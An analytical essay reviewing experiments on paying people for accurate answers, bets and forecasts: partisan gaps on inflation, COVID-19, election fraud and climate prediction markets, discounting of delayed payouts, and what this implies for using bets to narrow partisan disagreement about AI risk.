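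*The Fake News Effect* (2020) provides a better test of sincerity because it measures how people change their answers. In the experiment, participants made a guess, received a message that might be true or false, and could then revise the guess. Messages favoring each side were equally common. Someone who wants to support their party should already have done so with the first guess, and has no reason to move further toward the party's side after seeing the messages. But participants revised their guesses toward their party more often than against it, so they seem to have sincerely trusted the news that suited them.

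Peterson told Dolan that partisan divisions might shrink more on topics where being wrong has very serious consequences. The COVID-19 pandemic offered a partial test, because false beliefs about the virus could be dangerous. For *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment*, Peterson and Iyengar surveyed 1,447 Democrats and Republicans in July 2020. Respondents chose an article before each of five questions about the virus, and some could earn 25 cents or $1 for each correct answer. Without payment, the average gap between the parties was 29 points, close to the 32-point gap on older disputes that included immigration, climate change and voter fraud.

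Payment barely improved the answers about COVID-19. The share of correct answers rose by 1 point with the smaller payment and by 3 points with the larger one, and people chose much the same articles. The parties had developed a gap of almost 30 points within a few months of the pandemic's start, and most people seem to have meant their answers.

### Claims that people haven't heard before

People may give sincere partisan answers because they have no other way to judge a claim. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, tested this with 20 short statements about politics and society that participants were unlikely to have seen. Each was based on a finding from an academic journal that would please either liberals or conservatives, and the researchers altered half of the statements to contradict the finding. Liberals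 and conservatives judged which statements were true. The researchers measured partisan bias as how much more often people believed statements that suited their own side.

In the first experiment, 350 people received either a flat fee or a fee plus a bonus that rose by 10 cents for each correct judgment and fell by 10 cents for each wrong one. The second experiment, with 402 people, raised these amounts to $1.50. Participants couldn't lose their own money, but a bonus that can shrink is closer to a bet than the bonuses in most earlier studies, which could only grow.

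| Experiment and payment | True claims that suit own side | True claims that suit other side | False claims that suit own side | False claims that suit other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, flat fee | 68% | 40% | 52% | 26% |
| First, 10 cents won or lost | 66% | 47% | 42% | 25% |
| Second, flat fee | 63% | 33% | 51% | 20% |
| Second, $1.50 won or lost | 64% | 39% | 45% | 23% |

*Share of participants who judged each kind of claim to be true.*

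When participants were paid for accuracy, 66% of the bias persisted in the first experiment and 78% in the second. Increasing the payment 15-fold didn't reduce the bias more, although the two experiments aren't perfectly comparable because their participants came from different websites. Even with $1.50 at risk on every judgment, people believed false claims that suited their side (45%) more often than true claims that suited the other side (39%). Stein and colleagues calculate that the remaining bias cost the average participant $7.20, or 57% of the bonus.

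Perhaps people had no idea whether a claim was true and guessed based on their politics. The third experiment, with 592 people, tested this by letting them win or lose money only when they judged a claim true. Someone who wins W if the claim is true and loses L if it is false should call it true only if they think its chance of being true is above L/(W + L). This threshold was 25% for a group that could win $1.50 or lose 50 cents, 50% for a group with equal amounts, and 75% for a group that could win 50 cents or lose $1.50.

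If partisans were only guessing, most of the bias should have disappeared when the threshold was 75%, because nobody who is guessing is that sure. Payment reduced the bias most in that group, by 39% for true claims and 44% for false ones, but more than half of it remained. Stein and colleagues conclude that many of the judgments were confident. The experiment doesn't prove that participants were 75% sure, because some may not have worked out when it paid to call a claim true. But they were evidently willing to risk money on claims they had read a moment earlier.

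This seems to contradict the experiment by Bullock's team in which people who could earn a little for saying "don't know" did so about half the time. The kind of question probably explains the difference. Someone asked to place the unemployment rate on a line either has some idea of the number or doesn't. But a claim about society, such as that a policy reduces crime, sounds likely or unlikely depending on what a person already thinks, so people can feel confident without knowing any of the evidence. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* also points out that partisans may start with different knowledge because they follow different news outlets and social media feeds.

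Stein and colleagues recruited from two paid online task websites, and the conservatives in their sample were less conservative than those in the general population. Participants may also have tried to guess what social scientists believe. Both problems suggest that sincere partisan disagreement in the wider public is, if anything, greater than these experiments found.

### What a smaller gap proves

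Malka and Adelman think researchers have made too much of the reductions. Some had argued that misreporting was "good news for democracy", because people who hide an inconvenient fact from a pollster can still take it into account when they vote. Malka and Adelman reply that there is little evidence of insincerity on the questions partisans care most about. In one experiment they cite, the political scientist Adam Berinsky let some people finish a survey five minutes early if they said Barack Obama was not a Muslim. Bullock and Lenz estimate that the time was worth about $3 to each person. Among Republicans, 42% of those given the offer still said Obama was a Muslim, compared with 44% of those who weren't.

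They also argue that people who misreport their beliefs out of loyalty will act on that loyalty anyway. The economists Andrea Robbett and Peter Matthews paid people for correct answers to political questions. When the payment depended on each person's own answer, the partisan gap was about 5 points. When people voted in groups and were paid only if a majority was right, the gap was about 13 points, presumably because one vote was unlikely to affect the payment. Betting is more like answering alone, whereas an election is much more like the group vote. People might therefore be careful when they bet and go back to supporting their side in a poll or at the ballot box.

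Partisans can also give up a fact without giving up the view it supported. Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood showed people data that contradicted their views on a policy and paid some of them to interpret it correctly. Payment raised the share of correct answers by only 4.6 points on average, and people who read the data correctly often dismissed the study as not credible. Martin Bisgaard found that partisans accepted bad economic news about their own party's government and then decided that the government wasn't responsible for the economy. Malka and Adelman think factual beliefs are often replaceable justifications for a loyalty people already have.

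Payment can also change an answer that came from a sincere rule of thumb rather than from misreporting or congenial inference. Bullock and Lenz suggest that people may rely on a rule such as "my party manages the economy well," and that a bonus might lead them to realize that it isn't always right.

People's behavior outside surveys is another way to judge sincerity, and Bullock and Lenz find that evidence mixed. An early study of tax receipts suggested that people spent more after their party won an election, but the finding depended on unusual figures from one state in one year. Mutual-fund managers, however, put more money into companies run by people who share their politics, even though this lowers their returns. The managers mostly invest other people's money, but they have strong professional reasons to be right, and the bias was weaker among experienced managers. Enrollment in insurance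 under the Affordable Care Act also differed by party. Northwestern University's *Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share* describes a survey that interviewed people eight times during and after the 2020 presidential election, and concludes that people generally do believe the false claims they profess.

Graham gives the best reply to Malka and Adelman, arguing that someone who doesn't believe a claim shouldn't count as a believer just because they vote like one. A survey answer that predicts votes well may measure loyalty well but belief poorly. Graham's reanalysis also makes it hard to dismiss the reductions as a quirk of a few early studies. Paid answers are therefore probably better than unpaid ones for learning what Democrats and Republicans think will happen with AI.

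This reply doesn't address how easily people replace one justification with another. That is the more serious problem for betting, because someone who loses a bet on AI could do the same.

### Which of these cases AI risk resembles

None of these experiments asked about AI. The closest comparison is probably with the unfamiliar claims that Stein and colleagues used, because hardly anyone can check whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. COVID-19 in 2020 is also similar, since the parties had only recently taken positions on it, as they have on AI. In both cases most of the partisan gap remained when participants were paid.

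Respondents have less room to misreport their beliefs about AI than they did about the inauguration photographs. To misreport, a respondent must believe something other than what she says, and most people don't have a firm belief about the probability of extinction. But they can exaggerate, for instance by calling a remote risk "high" to show disapproval of the AI industry. Asking for a probability, or offering odds, would make exaggeration easier to detect.

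People can tell less easily which answer suits their party on AI than in the other cases. Stein and colleagues deliberately chose claims that would please one side, and in 2020 Republican and Democratic politicians were sending opposite messages about COVID-19. Republicans were the more worried party about AI as recently as 2023, and majorities of both parties now think it is developing too quickly, so a Republican trying to work out what other Republicans think will find conflicting clues. Congenial inference should therefore be weaker than it was for COVID-19, though it may strengthen if party leaders take clearer positions.

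The shares of Democrats and Republicans who see a high risk of extinction differ by 16 points. If payment reduced this gap by the quarter to a third that Graham found, 11 or 12 points would remain. This is only a rough estimate, because Graham's figures describe positions on a scale, while the poll counted people who chose one answer. The gap might shrink much more if people could decline to answer, as partisan gaps did when Bullock's team paid for "don't know". That seems more likely for a question such as how many jobs AI will eliminate next year, which few people could guess, than for one about whether AI will cause a serious accident, which people can answer from their general view of the technology.

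Most of the partisan disagreement about AI risk is therefore probably sincere, in the sense that a small payment wouldn't make it go away. People may still not have thought about it much. Participants in the experiments by Stein and colleagues formed beliefs about unfamiliar claims within moments and then risked money on them. If people treat AI the same way, many Democrats and Republicans would bet on what they told the pollster, and most of the gap would remain when they placed their bets.

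## Paying for forecasts of events that have not happened

Most of the payment experiments asked about things somebody already knew, such as the unemployment rate. Nobody yet knows how a bet on AI will turn out, so the closest match is a small group of studies in which researchers paid people for forecasts and waited to see who was right. Participants could win bonuses but didn't stake their own money. They were otherwise in much the same position as someone betting on AI, because they couldn't look up the answer and had to wait for their winnings.

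People paid for accuracy may give the answer they think the researchers believe. Graham and Yair (2022) point out in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie* that forecasts also remove this worry. If the question is who will be president on a certain day, both sides will accept the same answer when the day comes.

The drawback of paying for forecasts is that they measure the disputed belief only indirectly. Someone may be sure that fraud decided an election and still doubt that a court will act on it. Bets on near-term AI outcomes have the same weakness.

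### Inflation before and after the 2024 election

The largest effect of payment on forecasts comes from an inflation experiment in Rholes and Wabitsch's *When Talk Isn't Cheap* (2026), which they mark as preliminary. They surveyed 1,000 Americans in September 2024, under President Biden, and 1,017 in late March 2025, under President Trump. Because 517 people answered both surveys, the 2,017 responses came from 1,500 people.

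In an experiment by Rholes and Wabitsch, participants first forecast inflation over the next year as a single number. They then read the Federal Reserve's latest projections and made a second forecast, this time giving probabilities for a range of possible inflation rates. The researchers randomly assigned participants to be paid for accuracy on the first forecast, the second, both or neither. Everyone received $2 at once and a second payment a year later. The second payment was a flat $4 for the group with no accuracy incentive and up to $10 for the others, depending on how close the forecast came to actual inflation.

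The table shows the first forecasts, which participants made before they saw the Federal Reserve's figures.

| Survey and payment | Democrats, mean (median) | Republicans, mean (median) | Gap in means (points) | Gap in medians (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024, no accuracy incentive | 2.1% (2.0%) | 7.3% (3.0%) | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| September 2024, accuracy incentive | 0.2% (1.9%) | 2.4% (2.0%) | 2.2 | 0.1 |
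| March 2025, no accuracy incentive | 14.9% (5.0%) | −1.6% (1.8%) | 16.5 | 3.2 |
| March 2025, accuracy incentive | 6.3% (4.0%) | −0.6% (2.0%) | 6.9 | 2.0 |

Without payment, each party expected higher inflation when the other party held the presidency. Payment narrowed the gap both times, mainly by lowering the forecasts of the party out of power.

Rholes and Wabitsch measure the gap with the Wasserstein distance, which compares all of the two parties' forecasts and not just their averages. It is the average number of percentage points by which Democrats' inflation forecasts would have to move to match Republicans'. Payment reduced it from 8.6 to 2.2 points in the first survey (75%) and from 18.2 to 6.1 in the second (66%), hence their summary figure of about 70%. To test whether chance could explain the reductions, they shuffled the payment labels 100,000 times. A reduction at least as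 large as the real one appeared in 0.6% of the shuffles for the first survey and in fewer than 0.1% for the second.

Averages are sensitive to extreme answers, and the Democratic average of 14.9%, against a median of 5%, shows that some Democrats gave very high forecasts. With payment, the gap between the medians in March 2025 fell by a little over a third, from 3.2 points to 2.0. That is close to the average effect of payment in the research that PoliSciData summarizes. Payment seems to have done more to remove extreme forecasts than to narrow the gap between typical Democrats and Republicans.

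Some of the wild forecasts were probably careless rather than partisan. In September 2024, payment lowered independents' average forecast from 8.4% to 3.4%, about as much as it lowered the Republican average, though independents have no party to support. Payment for the first forecast also made people 13 percentage points less likely to give a round number, which suggests they were thinking harder. But carelessness alone can't explain why payment had little effect on Democrats' typical answers under Biden and a large effect on their forecasts under Trump, when the task differed only in who was president.

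Payment also made forecasts more stable among people who answered both surveys. When the presidency changed hands, unpaid Democrats revised their forecasts much more than unpaid Republicans and independents did. Payment removed about 90% of this difference.

About 30% of the gap remained, and Rholes and Wabitsch trace it to people who are pessimistic about the economy. Among participants who expected the economy to strengthen over the following year, payment made the parties' forecasts statistically indistinguishable. Among the rest, a gap persisted, and even when paid for accuracy, supporters of the president's party moved further toward the Federal Reserve's figure than its opponents did. The researchers take this as a sign of motivated reasoning but acknowledge that they haven't demonstrated the mechanism.

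A similar pattern appears in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's regular survey of consumers, which doesn't pay for accuracy. Among optimists, the gap between Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning states was 72% smaller for people who had taken the survey at least five times than for newer participants, but among pessimists it was no smaller. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because it uses a person's state in place of their party and treats practice at answering surveys as a substitute for money.

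### Graham's forecasts of the economy

Matthew Graham reached almost the opposite conclusion about the same period. After Trump's victory, Democrats became much more negative about the economy and Republicans much more positive, and many observers suspected that people were just cheering for their side. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Graham tested this in April and May 2025. More than 2,800 people predicted economic growth, unemployment and inflation before the government published the figures, and a randomly chosen group could earn $2 for the correct number.

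Republicans' predictions were 0.44 standard deviations more favorable than Democrats' without the bonus and 0.38 with it. This 14% reduction in the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. When Graham instead looked at whether people expected conditions to improve, stay the same or worsen, the gap didn't shrink at all.

The bonus made people spend longer on the questions and made them more likely to leave the survey page, apparently to look things up. Graham also asked participants to write down their thoughts before answering, and these notes were much the same in content with and without the bonus. People who could earn money tried harder but still reached their party's usual conclusion, which counts against the idea that money makes partisans reason more even-handedly.

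Both studies paid for numerical forecasts and recruited from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. Two differences between the studies seem important.

Whether payment narrows the gap depends partly on how the gap is measured. If a Democrat would forecast 15% inflation without payment but forecasts 8% with it, that is a large change in Wasserstein distance, but the number of people who expect things to get worse stays the same. Payment didn't change the direction of the disagreement in the inflation experiment either. In March 2025, the median Democrat who could earn money still expected twice as much inflation as the median Republican.

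The studies also differ in how much room people had to exaggerate. Graham's statistics were due soon, so recent figures, which were easy to find, were a good guide. Inflation over a whole year is more uncertain, and few people have practice at estimating it. Inflation was only one of Graham's three statistics, and it was the one participants forecast least consistently. Graham's participants may therefore have given fewer wild answers for payment to correct.

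The studies conflict over what the gap means. Rholes and Wabitsch attribute most of it to cheap talk, meaning answers that people give because nothing depends on them, while Graham considers it mostly genuine. Graham's view seems closer to the truth for the typical respondent. When Binder, Couture and Smit asked consumers what they had in mind when they thought about future inflation, consumers most often mentioned tariffs and Trump. Democrats who believed that tariffs would raise prices had a sincere reason to expect higher inflation in 2025. However, Graham's study can't rule out a small effect, and neither study used a nationally representative sample.

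This suggests that paying people for accurate forecasts would discourage absurd answers about how many jobs AI will eliminate next year, but would do little to change their answers about whether the total will rise.

### Covid-19 cases and Trump's reinstatement

Payment didn't narrow the partisan gap in an early test on Covid-19. Allcott, Boxell and colleagues (2020), in *Polarization and public health*, surveyed 2,000 American adults on April 4–7, 2020. They told participants how many cases the country had confirmed by the end of March and asked how many more it would confirm in April. They offered 1,013 of the participants a chance to earn money. Ten of them, picked at random, would each get $100 minus a dollar for every percentage point by which their prediction missed.

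Strong Democrats predicted 231,129 new cases on average, and strong Republicans predicted 174,491. The gap was slightly larger among people who could earn money, but that increase could easily be due to chance.

The payment was small, but that probably doesn't explain the result. A Republican who was sure the Democrats' figure was right but gave the Republican one would have missed by about 25%. With about a 1% chance of being picked, that answer would have cost about 24 cents on average. The raffle tickets that Bullock's team offered in 2008 were worth less but still cut the gap by about half. Payment also narrowed the gap when Allcott and colleagues asked an explicitly political question, so it could change answers when people were hiding what they believed.

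People's movements also suggest that they believed what they said. Using location data from about 45 million mobile devices, Allcott and colleagues compared strongly Republican counties with strongly Democratic ones, adjusting for local infections, population density and state policy. People in the Republican counties made about 11.5% more visits to shops, restaurants and other public places in the week of April 6, and 15.2% more in the week of May 11. County averages don't show what any one person believed, but few people would risk infection to support a party line they didn't believe.

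The country confirmed 901,670 new cases in April, about four times what Democrats had predicted and five times what Republicans had. If a typical Democrat and a typical Republican had bet on whether the number would exceed 200,000, the Democrat would have won, but both would have had reason to raise their estimates by far more than the gap between them. Something similar could happen with AI if progress is faster than both sides expect.

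Graham and Yair used predictions to study whether Republicans really believed that fraud had cost Trump the 2020 election. In late November 2020, they asked 934 Republicans who would be president on January 21, and 26.6% said Trump. They then let the same people choose between two tickets for a $100 drawing, one that could win only if Trump was president on that date and one that could win only if Biden was. Only 20.9% chose the Trump ticket. About a fifth of the Republicans who had predicted Trump therefore abandoned that prediction when money depended on it.

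Because the same people answered twice, some may have changed their answer only because they were asked again. Graham and Yair avoided this in their second experiment by randomly dividing 4,885 people, including 2,064 Republicans and 2,278 Democrats, into two groups. In July 2021, some of Trump's supporters were predicting that new evidence of fraud would return him to the presidency by the end of August. One group said whether they thought this would happen, while the other chose between tickets for a $500 drawing on September 1.

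When no money was offered, 14.9% of Republicans and 7.6% of Democrats predicted Trump's return. When money was offered, 14.5% and 8.3% did. The partisan gap fell from 7.3 points to 6.2, but with a standard error of 1.9 points the change could easily be chance. Graham and Yair conclude that more than 90% of the Republicans who made the prediction were sincere.

The 14.5% figure may overstate how many Republicans sincerely expected Trump's return. Democrats had no obvious reason to cheer for it, so the 8% who chose that ticket were probably confused, careless or afraid that it would happen. If about as many Republicans were careless or confused, sincere believers made up only about half of the 14.5%. Payment evidently did little to remove this kind of answer, though it did curb wild inflation forecasts. The tickets are also a poor measure of confidence, because anyone who thinks an outcome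 is more likely than not should pick it, whether they put the chance at 51% or 99%.

In the same survey, 55% of Republicans asked directly agreed that Biden had won only because of fraud, almost four times the share who expected Trump's return. Most of these people could have bet against Trump's return, won, and still believed that the election was stolen. Graham and Yair tried several other ways to test whether respondents were insincere about the fraud claim, such as asking them to be honest and running a list experiment, and none made a clear difference. *Expressive Responding and Belief in 2020 Election Fraud* (2024), the published version of their paper, adds a third request for honesty and reaches the same conclusion.

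### How much delay weakens a bet

A person who gives the party's answer enjoys it immediately but pays for it only when the question resolves. People usually value later money less, so a distant payment should do less to discourage partisan answers. To allow for this when setting their payments, Rholes and Wabitsch assumed an annual discount factor of 0.8, taken from research on military downsizing. A payment due in t years is then worth 0.8^t times its face value today. This implies people would want 25% interest to wait a year, far more than a savings account pays.

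At this rate, $10 due in one year is worth $8 now, and $10 due in four years is worth about $4.10. The Republican in the earlier example gives up the party-friendly answer once an immediate payment exceeds 75 cents. If the payment were due in four years, it would have to exceed $1.83.

Delay is an even bigger problem when both sides pay their stakes upfront. Suppose two people each deposit $10 and the winner collects $20 when the question resolves. Someone with an annual discount factor of 0.8 who must wait a year should accept only if they think their chance of winning is at least 62.5%, because $20 in a year is worth $16 to them now. The last column of the table shows how the required chance rises with the delay.

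| Time until payment | Value now of $10 | Payment needed to change the Republican's answer | Chance of winning needed to deposit $10 at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (next spring) | $9.28 | $0.81 | 54% |
| 1 year | $8.00 | $0.94 | 62.5% |
| 2 years | $6.40 | $1.17 | 78% |
| 4 years (late 2030) | $4.10 | $1.83 | Not worth it even if certain |
| 10 years | $1.07 | $6.98 | Not worth it even if certain |

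If the deposit earns no interest, nobody with this discount factor should accept an even-odds bet that settles in late 2030, however sure they are, because the $20 payout is worth only $8.19 today, less than the $10 stake. A refusal therefore isn't evidence of what the person believes. Bettors can reduce this problem by putting the stakes in an account that earns interest, or by paying only when the question resolves. Paying later keeps people willing to bet, but it doesn't restore their incentive to be accurate, because the possible loss is as distant as the possible gain. A payment due in four years would have to be about $19.50 to matter as much as $10 due next year.

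People vary in how patient they are, so the figures in the table are only illustrative. The experiments also give little sign that delay matters as much as the table implies. Rholes and Wabitsch made people wait a year and found the largest effect, while Allcott and colleagues and Graham and Yair asked about events at most two months away and mostly found no effect. This comparison is weak because none of these researchers varied the delay, and Rholes and Wabitsch's inflation experiment also offered more money and asked a different kind of question. But if payment works mainly by prompting people to treat a question as factual, as the similar results for small and large payments suggest, a distant payment might work nearly as well as one due next month.

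Tying up money is a bigger problem for large bets, because people are more likely to care about the amount. Someone who deposits $1,000 until 2030 can't use it for four years, and many people who are confident in their forecast will decline for that reason alone. A bet that settles next spring avoids most of this cost, but it can only cover what AI does in the next few months.

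## Whether betting changes what people believe

Payment changes many people's answers, but betting narrows disagreement about AI risk only if it also changes what they think after the payments end. Researchers therefore have to survey people again when no money depends on their answers.

People who bet on AI outcomes may change their answers about AI risk without changing their beliefs. After weeks of betting on a topic, participants can probably guess what the researchers hope to find, and some will answer accordingly. A belief that does change can also change back after a week.

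### How a bet could change a belief

Suppose Ruth, the Democrat who expects AI companies to report more serious accidents this year than last, bets $10 at even odds that they will. She now has a reason to read about AI accidents until the figures come out. If she loses several bets like this, she might decide that she has misjudged the industry. If she bets on a prediction market, she can also see from a price of 30 cents that other traders, with their own money at risk, think a rise is unlikely.

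Reading more doesn't always change people's conclusions. In Graham's 2025 study of economic forecasts, people who could earn a bonus tried harder but still reached their party's usual answer. Peterson and Iyengar's participants kept choosing partisan news even when they were paid for accuracy. A bet that stays open for weeks might change beliefs more, because the bettor will keep running into news about it, including news they wouldn't have chosen.

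Losing a bet is harder to ignore than being wrong without one, but according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), forecasters whose predictions fail can always make excuses, such as that the event almost happened or will happen later. A single loss is also weak evidence, since an event with a 65% chance fails to happen about a third of the time. Wins and losses should therefore mostly influence people who make many bets.

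### Two climate prediction markets

The closest thing to a proper test is about climate change. *Participating in a climate prediction market increases concern about global warming* (Cerf, Matz and MacIver, 2023) describes two field studies, from 2018 and 2022. American participants in both received $20 each to bet on events in the following days or weeks, such as whether California would have more than 5,500 wildfires by a certain date. They kept their winnings and could lose the $20 but not their own money, so the studies fall between an accuracy incentive and a true stake.

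For the 2018 study, the researchers sought out people with opposing views on global warming, partly from a Reddit group for climate skeptics. Of the 143 participants, 70 said global warming was happening (believers) and 73 said it wasn't (doubters). The researchers randomly chose 70 people, half of them believers, to bet for two months, while the other 73 only answered the surveys. Participants bet against one another. If one person offered 55 cents that an event would happen, the bet took effect only when someone else put up 45 cents against it.

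The study found no overall effect of betting on concern about climate change, with an estimated change of −0.005 points on a seven-point scale. The paper reports a standard error of 0.015, which is inconsistent with its t-value of −0.04, but a standard error of 0.15 would fit. If 0.15 is correct, the estimate is less precise than reported, and the study was too small to detect an effect of about a tenth of a point.

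Participants who won more bets became more concerned. Each additional win was associated with a rise of 0.007 points, so someone who won ten more bets than another participant would have gained about 0.07 points more. Cerf, Matz and Maciver add in the manuscript version of the paper, *Participating in a climate prediction market can increase concern about global warming*, that concern fell among unsuccessful bettors. This follows from the other results, since concern rose among the winners but the average didn't change.

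A doubter who wins money by betting against record temperatures should become less concerned, yet winning was associated with more concern among both believers and doubters. Perhaps the doubters who won had bet with the climate scientists, or perhaps people who paid more attention both won more and worried more. Winning may also have put people in a good mood about the topic, a possibility the researchers raise because their comparison group had nothing to win.

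The 2022 study dealt with that problem by giving the comparison group its own market, on sports and entertainment. It was also much larger. The researchers recruited 1,754 Americans on Prolific, then removed 134 who rushed or failed an attention check and 615 who were already at or next to the top of the concern scale. They randomly assigned the remaining 1,005 to the two markets. The analysis covers the 664 who placed at least 15 bets and spent at least $10, with 356 in the climate market and 308 in the other.

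Each market ran for 35 days and offered one new bet a day. Participants saw the results of earlier bets, the source that would settle the new one and, where possible, a graph of past values. They could then abstain or bet between 1 cent and $1 on "yes" or "no". A bet didn't need another participant to take the other side, so there was no market price to learn from.

About a week after the last bet, participants in the climate market scored higher than those in the sports market on all three measures. The concern questions were mostly about beliefs, such as whether humans cause climate change, how much risk it poses and whether it is a scam. The support questions were about remedies, such as whether the government should make climate change a priority.

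| Outcome in the 2022 study | Effect of the climate market | Effect in standard deviations | Did it vary with winnings? | Did it vary with ideology? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern (1 to 7) | +0.12 points | 0.08 | No clear sign | No clear sign |
| Support for action (1 to 7) | +0.13 points | 0.09 | No clear sign | Larger among conservatives |
| Knowledge (20 questions) | +1.58 correct answers | 0.52 | Larger among winners | No clear sign |

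The effect on concern is statistically solid but tiny, equivalent to one participant in eight moving up by one point. The effect on knowledge is much bigger. People in the climate market answered about 10 of the 20 questions correctly, compared with 8.4 in the sports market. They evidently learned a good deal about the climate, but it changed their overall view very little.

Winning or losing bets doesn't seem to have caused the change in concern, which was about the same for people who won a lot and people who won little. The researchers had also set the thresholds for the early bets badly, so almost all of those bets resolved the way a climate skeptic would have predicted. Participants responded by betting more cautiously on later questions, but their concern still rose.

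The most likely cause is therefore information, or simply attention. Five weeks of daily questions about wildfires and carbon dioxide might make people a little more worried even without betting. Comparison with the sports market can't rule this out, because its participants neither bet on the climate nor read about it. Testing it would have required a third group that saw the same questions and graphs every day but didn't bet. Cerf and colleagues say they can't identify the mechanism and don't know whether the changes last.

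The case for betting on AI outcomes depends on the results being able to either raise or lower people's concern. If people grow more concerned whichever way the bets turn out, a market on AI accidents would work more like an awareness campaign, and skeptical forecasters would have good reason to object to it.

### Whether the climate market narrowed the gap

A rise in concern narrows the disagreement only if the less concerned side's concern rises more. If liberals average 5.5 on the concern scale and conservatives 4.0, and betting adds 0.12 to both, the gap is still 1.5 points. Cerf and colleagues present it as good news that the effect on concern didn't depend on ideology. That is good news for anyone who wants to raise concern, but an equal effect on both sides doesn't reduce disagreement.

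The study doesn't give separate results for liberals and conservatives. It tested whether the effect of betting changed with ideology, but the sample was too small for that test to reveal much. The overall effect on concern has a standard error of 0.045. If the sample split evenly into liberals and conservatives, the difference between the two groups' effects would have a standard error of about 0.09, twice as large. Even if betting had raised concern by 0.18 points among conservatives and 0.06 among liberals, the study would probably have missed the difference.

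Support for action is the only measure on which the two sides seem to have moved closer. The climate market raised support by an additional 0.077 points for each step to the right on the ideology scale, so a participant three steps more conservative than another gained about 0.23 points more. The evidence is only moderately strong (p = 0.033), and this was one of several exploratory tests, so the result could be due to chance. According to a box in the published paper, the shift in *concern* was sometimes stronger among conservatives, but the main-text results don't support this.

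By contrast, the 2018 study provides weak evidence that betting widened the gap between believers and doubters. Betting moved believers about 0.14 points further toward concern than doubters (p = 0.089).

The researchers removed 615 people for being highly concerned already. They made up 38% of those who passed the checks, and most were probably liberals. A market open to everyone would include these people, whose scores could hardly rise. If everyone else's concern rose, the average gap between liberals and conservatives would shrink, partly because the scale stops at 7.

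An equal shift in forecasts can narrow the gap between two camps as a ratio without narrowing it in percentage points. If betting added one percentage point to every forecaster's probability of existential catastrophe, the skeptical camp would go from 0.12% to 1.12%, a change its members would consider enormous, and the concerned camp would go from 20% to 21%. They would still be about 20 points apart, but the concerned estimate would be 19 times the skeptical one, down from 167 times.

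### Forecasting tournaments and political moderation

In a study published in 2019, the psychologists Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes looked directly for convergence. Participants competed to make accurate forecasts in a tournament rather than betting. *Why good forecasters become better people* (Harford, 2018) reports that the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to the tournament or to a control group that made no forecasts. One question was whether President Trump would announce a withdrawal from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, in his first 100 days.

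By the end, the forecasters held more moderate views on a range of policies than the control group and were less inclined to see their opponents as extremists. This kind of change would narrow a partisan gap, because people on both sides moved toward the middle. In the climate market, by contrast, people mostly moved in one direction.

Harford doesn't say how large the effect was, so it could be as small as the one in the climate market. It's also unclear who was compared with whom. Harford describes a tournament of several months with random assignment, while Mellers describes a two-year tournament and a comparison between people who "actively engaged" in forecasting and people who didn't forecast. If the researchers left out people who signed up and then lost interest, some of the apparent moderation may come from who stayed rather than from changed views. People with extreme political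 views might well tire of forecasting sooner.

The result is still plausible, because forecasting requires people to do things that partisans usually avoid. Harford compares it to explaining how a policy such as the Affordable Care Act works. Most people who are asked to do this find that they can't, and they become more moderate. A forecaster also has to imagine how the less likely outcome could happen, which tends to reduce overconfidence. Neither effect depends on money or on who turns out to be right.

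Tetlock puts more weight on the effect of being watched. *Tetlock on the power of precise predictions to counter political polarization* quotes the argument that forecasters were less inclined to make bold, ideological predictions because they could see their competitors' predictions. People don't want to look stupid, and modest forecasts are more often right. Tetlock expected a public tournament between two political camps to bring them closer together.

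That mechanism could narrow the gap between stated forecasts without changing anyone's mind. For example, a forecaster might privately believe 80% but submit 65% to avoid embarrassment. The attitude surveys suggest that people's views changed too, since their opinions on trade policy weren't scored. But after months in a contest that rewarded balance, they may have felt that they ought to sound balanced in the surveys too.

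Tournaments also differ from bets in ways that could matter. A forecaster gives a probability and can revise it whenever the news changes, while a bettor picks a side and usually has to stay on it. Tournaments also typically cover dozens of questions, while two people who disagree about AI may make only one or two bets.

### Learning from other traders

In a prediction market, people can learn from the price as well as from the outcome. Suppose a trader starts with probability p and sees a market price m. If the trader gives the price a weight w between 0 and 1, the new probability is (1 − w)p + wm. When two traders give the price the same weight, the gap between their probabilities shrinks to (1 − w) times its old size, whatever the price is.

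In the earlier example, the market price is 30 cents. Suppose a skeptical trader puts the probability at 5% and a concerned trader puts it at 60%. If both give the price a weight of one-third, their estimates move to about 13% and 50%, and the gap falls from 55 points to 37. If only the concerned trader pays attention to the price, the gap falls to 45. The gap narrows even if the price is wrong, which is a reason to be careful about treating convergence as progress.

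Market prices probably change bettors' beliefs the least. Anyone who fully accepts the price has no reason to trade, so the people who bet are those who trust their own judgment more. A price might therefore narrow disagreement more among people who only read it than among people who bet.

*Betting and Belief* (Nay, Van der Linden and Gilligan, 2016) uses a computer simulation to study how quickly traders might learn from one another. Half of the simulated traders start out believing that carbon dioxide drives global temperature, and the other half believe that the sun does. They bet on the temperature six years ahead and update their forecasts each year with the latest data. At the end of the six years, if a trader's richest social contact is richer than they are, the trader may adopt that contact's theory, with a probability that depends on how ideological the trader is.

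The traders mostly converge on whichever theory is true in the simulated world. In networks where people with opposing views often know each other, the share who hold the true theory rises from 50% to 75% in about 12 years, or two rounds of betting. When nearly all contacts are between like-minded people, the same rise takes 18 to 24 years, or three to four rounds. Traders also converge faster when they have more contacts. They converge more slowly when there are more traders, which Nay and colleagues couldn't explain.

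The simulation helps show what slows learning, but it can't show that betting changes beliefs, because its rules guarantee that betting does. The simulated traders change theories only by copying richer contacts, and they never blame a loss on bad luck. Nay and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't compare worlds with and without a market, since the market is the only source of new beliefs in their model.

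If real people learn in anything like this way, bets should narrow disagreement less between Democrats and Republicans than between skeptical and concerned forecasters. Many partisans have few friends in the other party, so they would seldom notice that the other side was winning its bets. Skeptical and concerned forecasters often read each other's work and enter the same tournaments.

When Nay and colleagues ran the simulation with real temperatures from 1931 to 2014, the traders moved toward the wrong theory until the early 1970s, then switched. Until about then, greenhouse gases hadn't warmed the planet enough to stand out from natural variation, so traders who attributed warming to the sun did better. If AI is dangerous in a way that becomes visible only late, years of settled bets could lead people to agree that it is safe.

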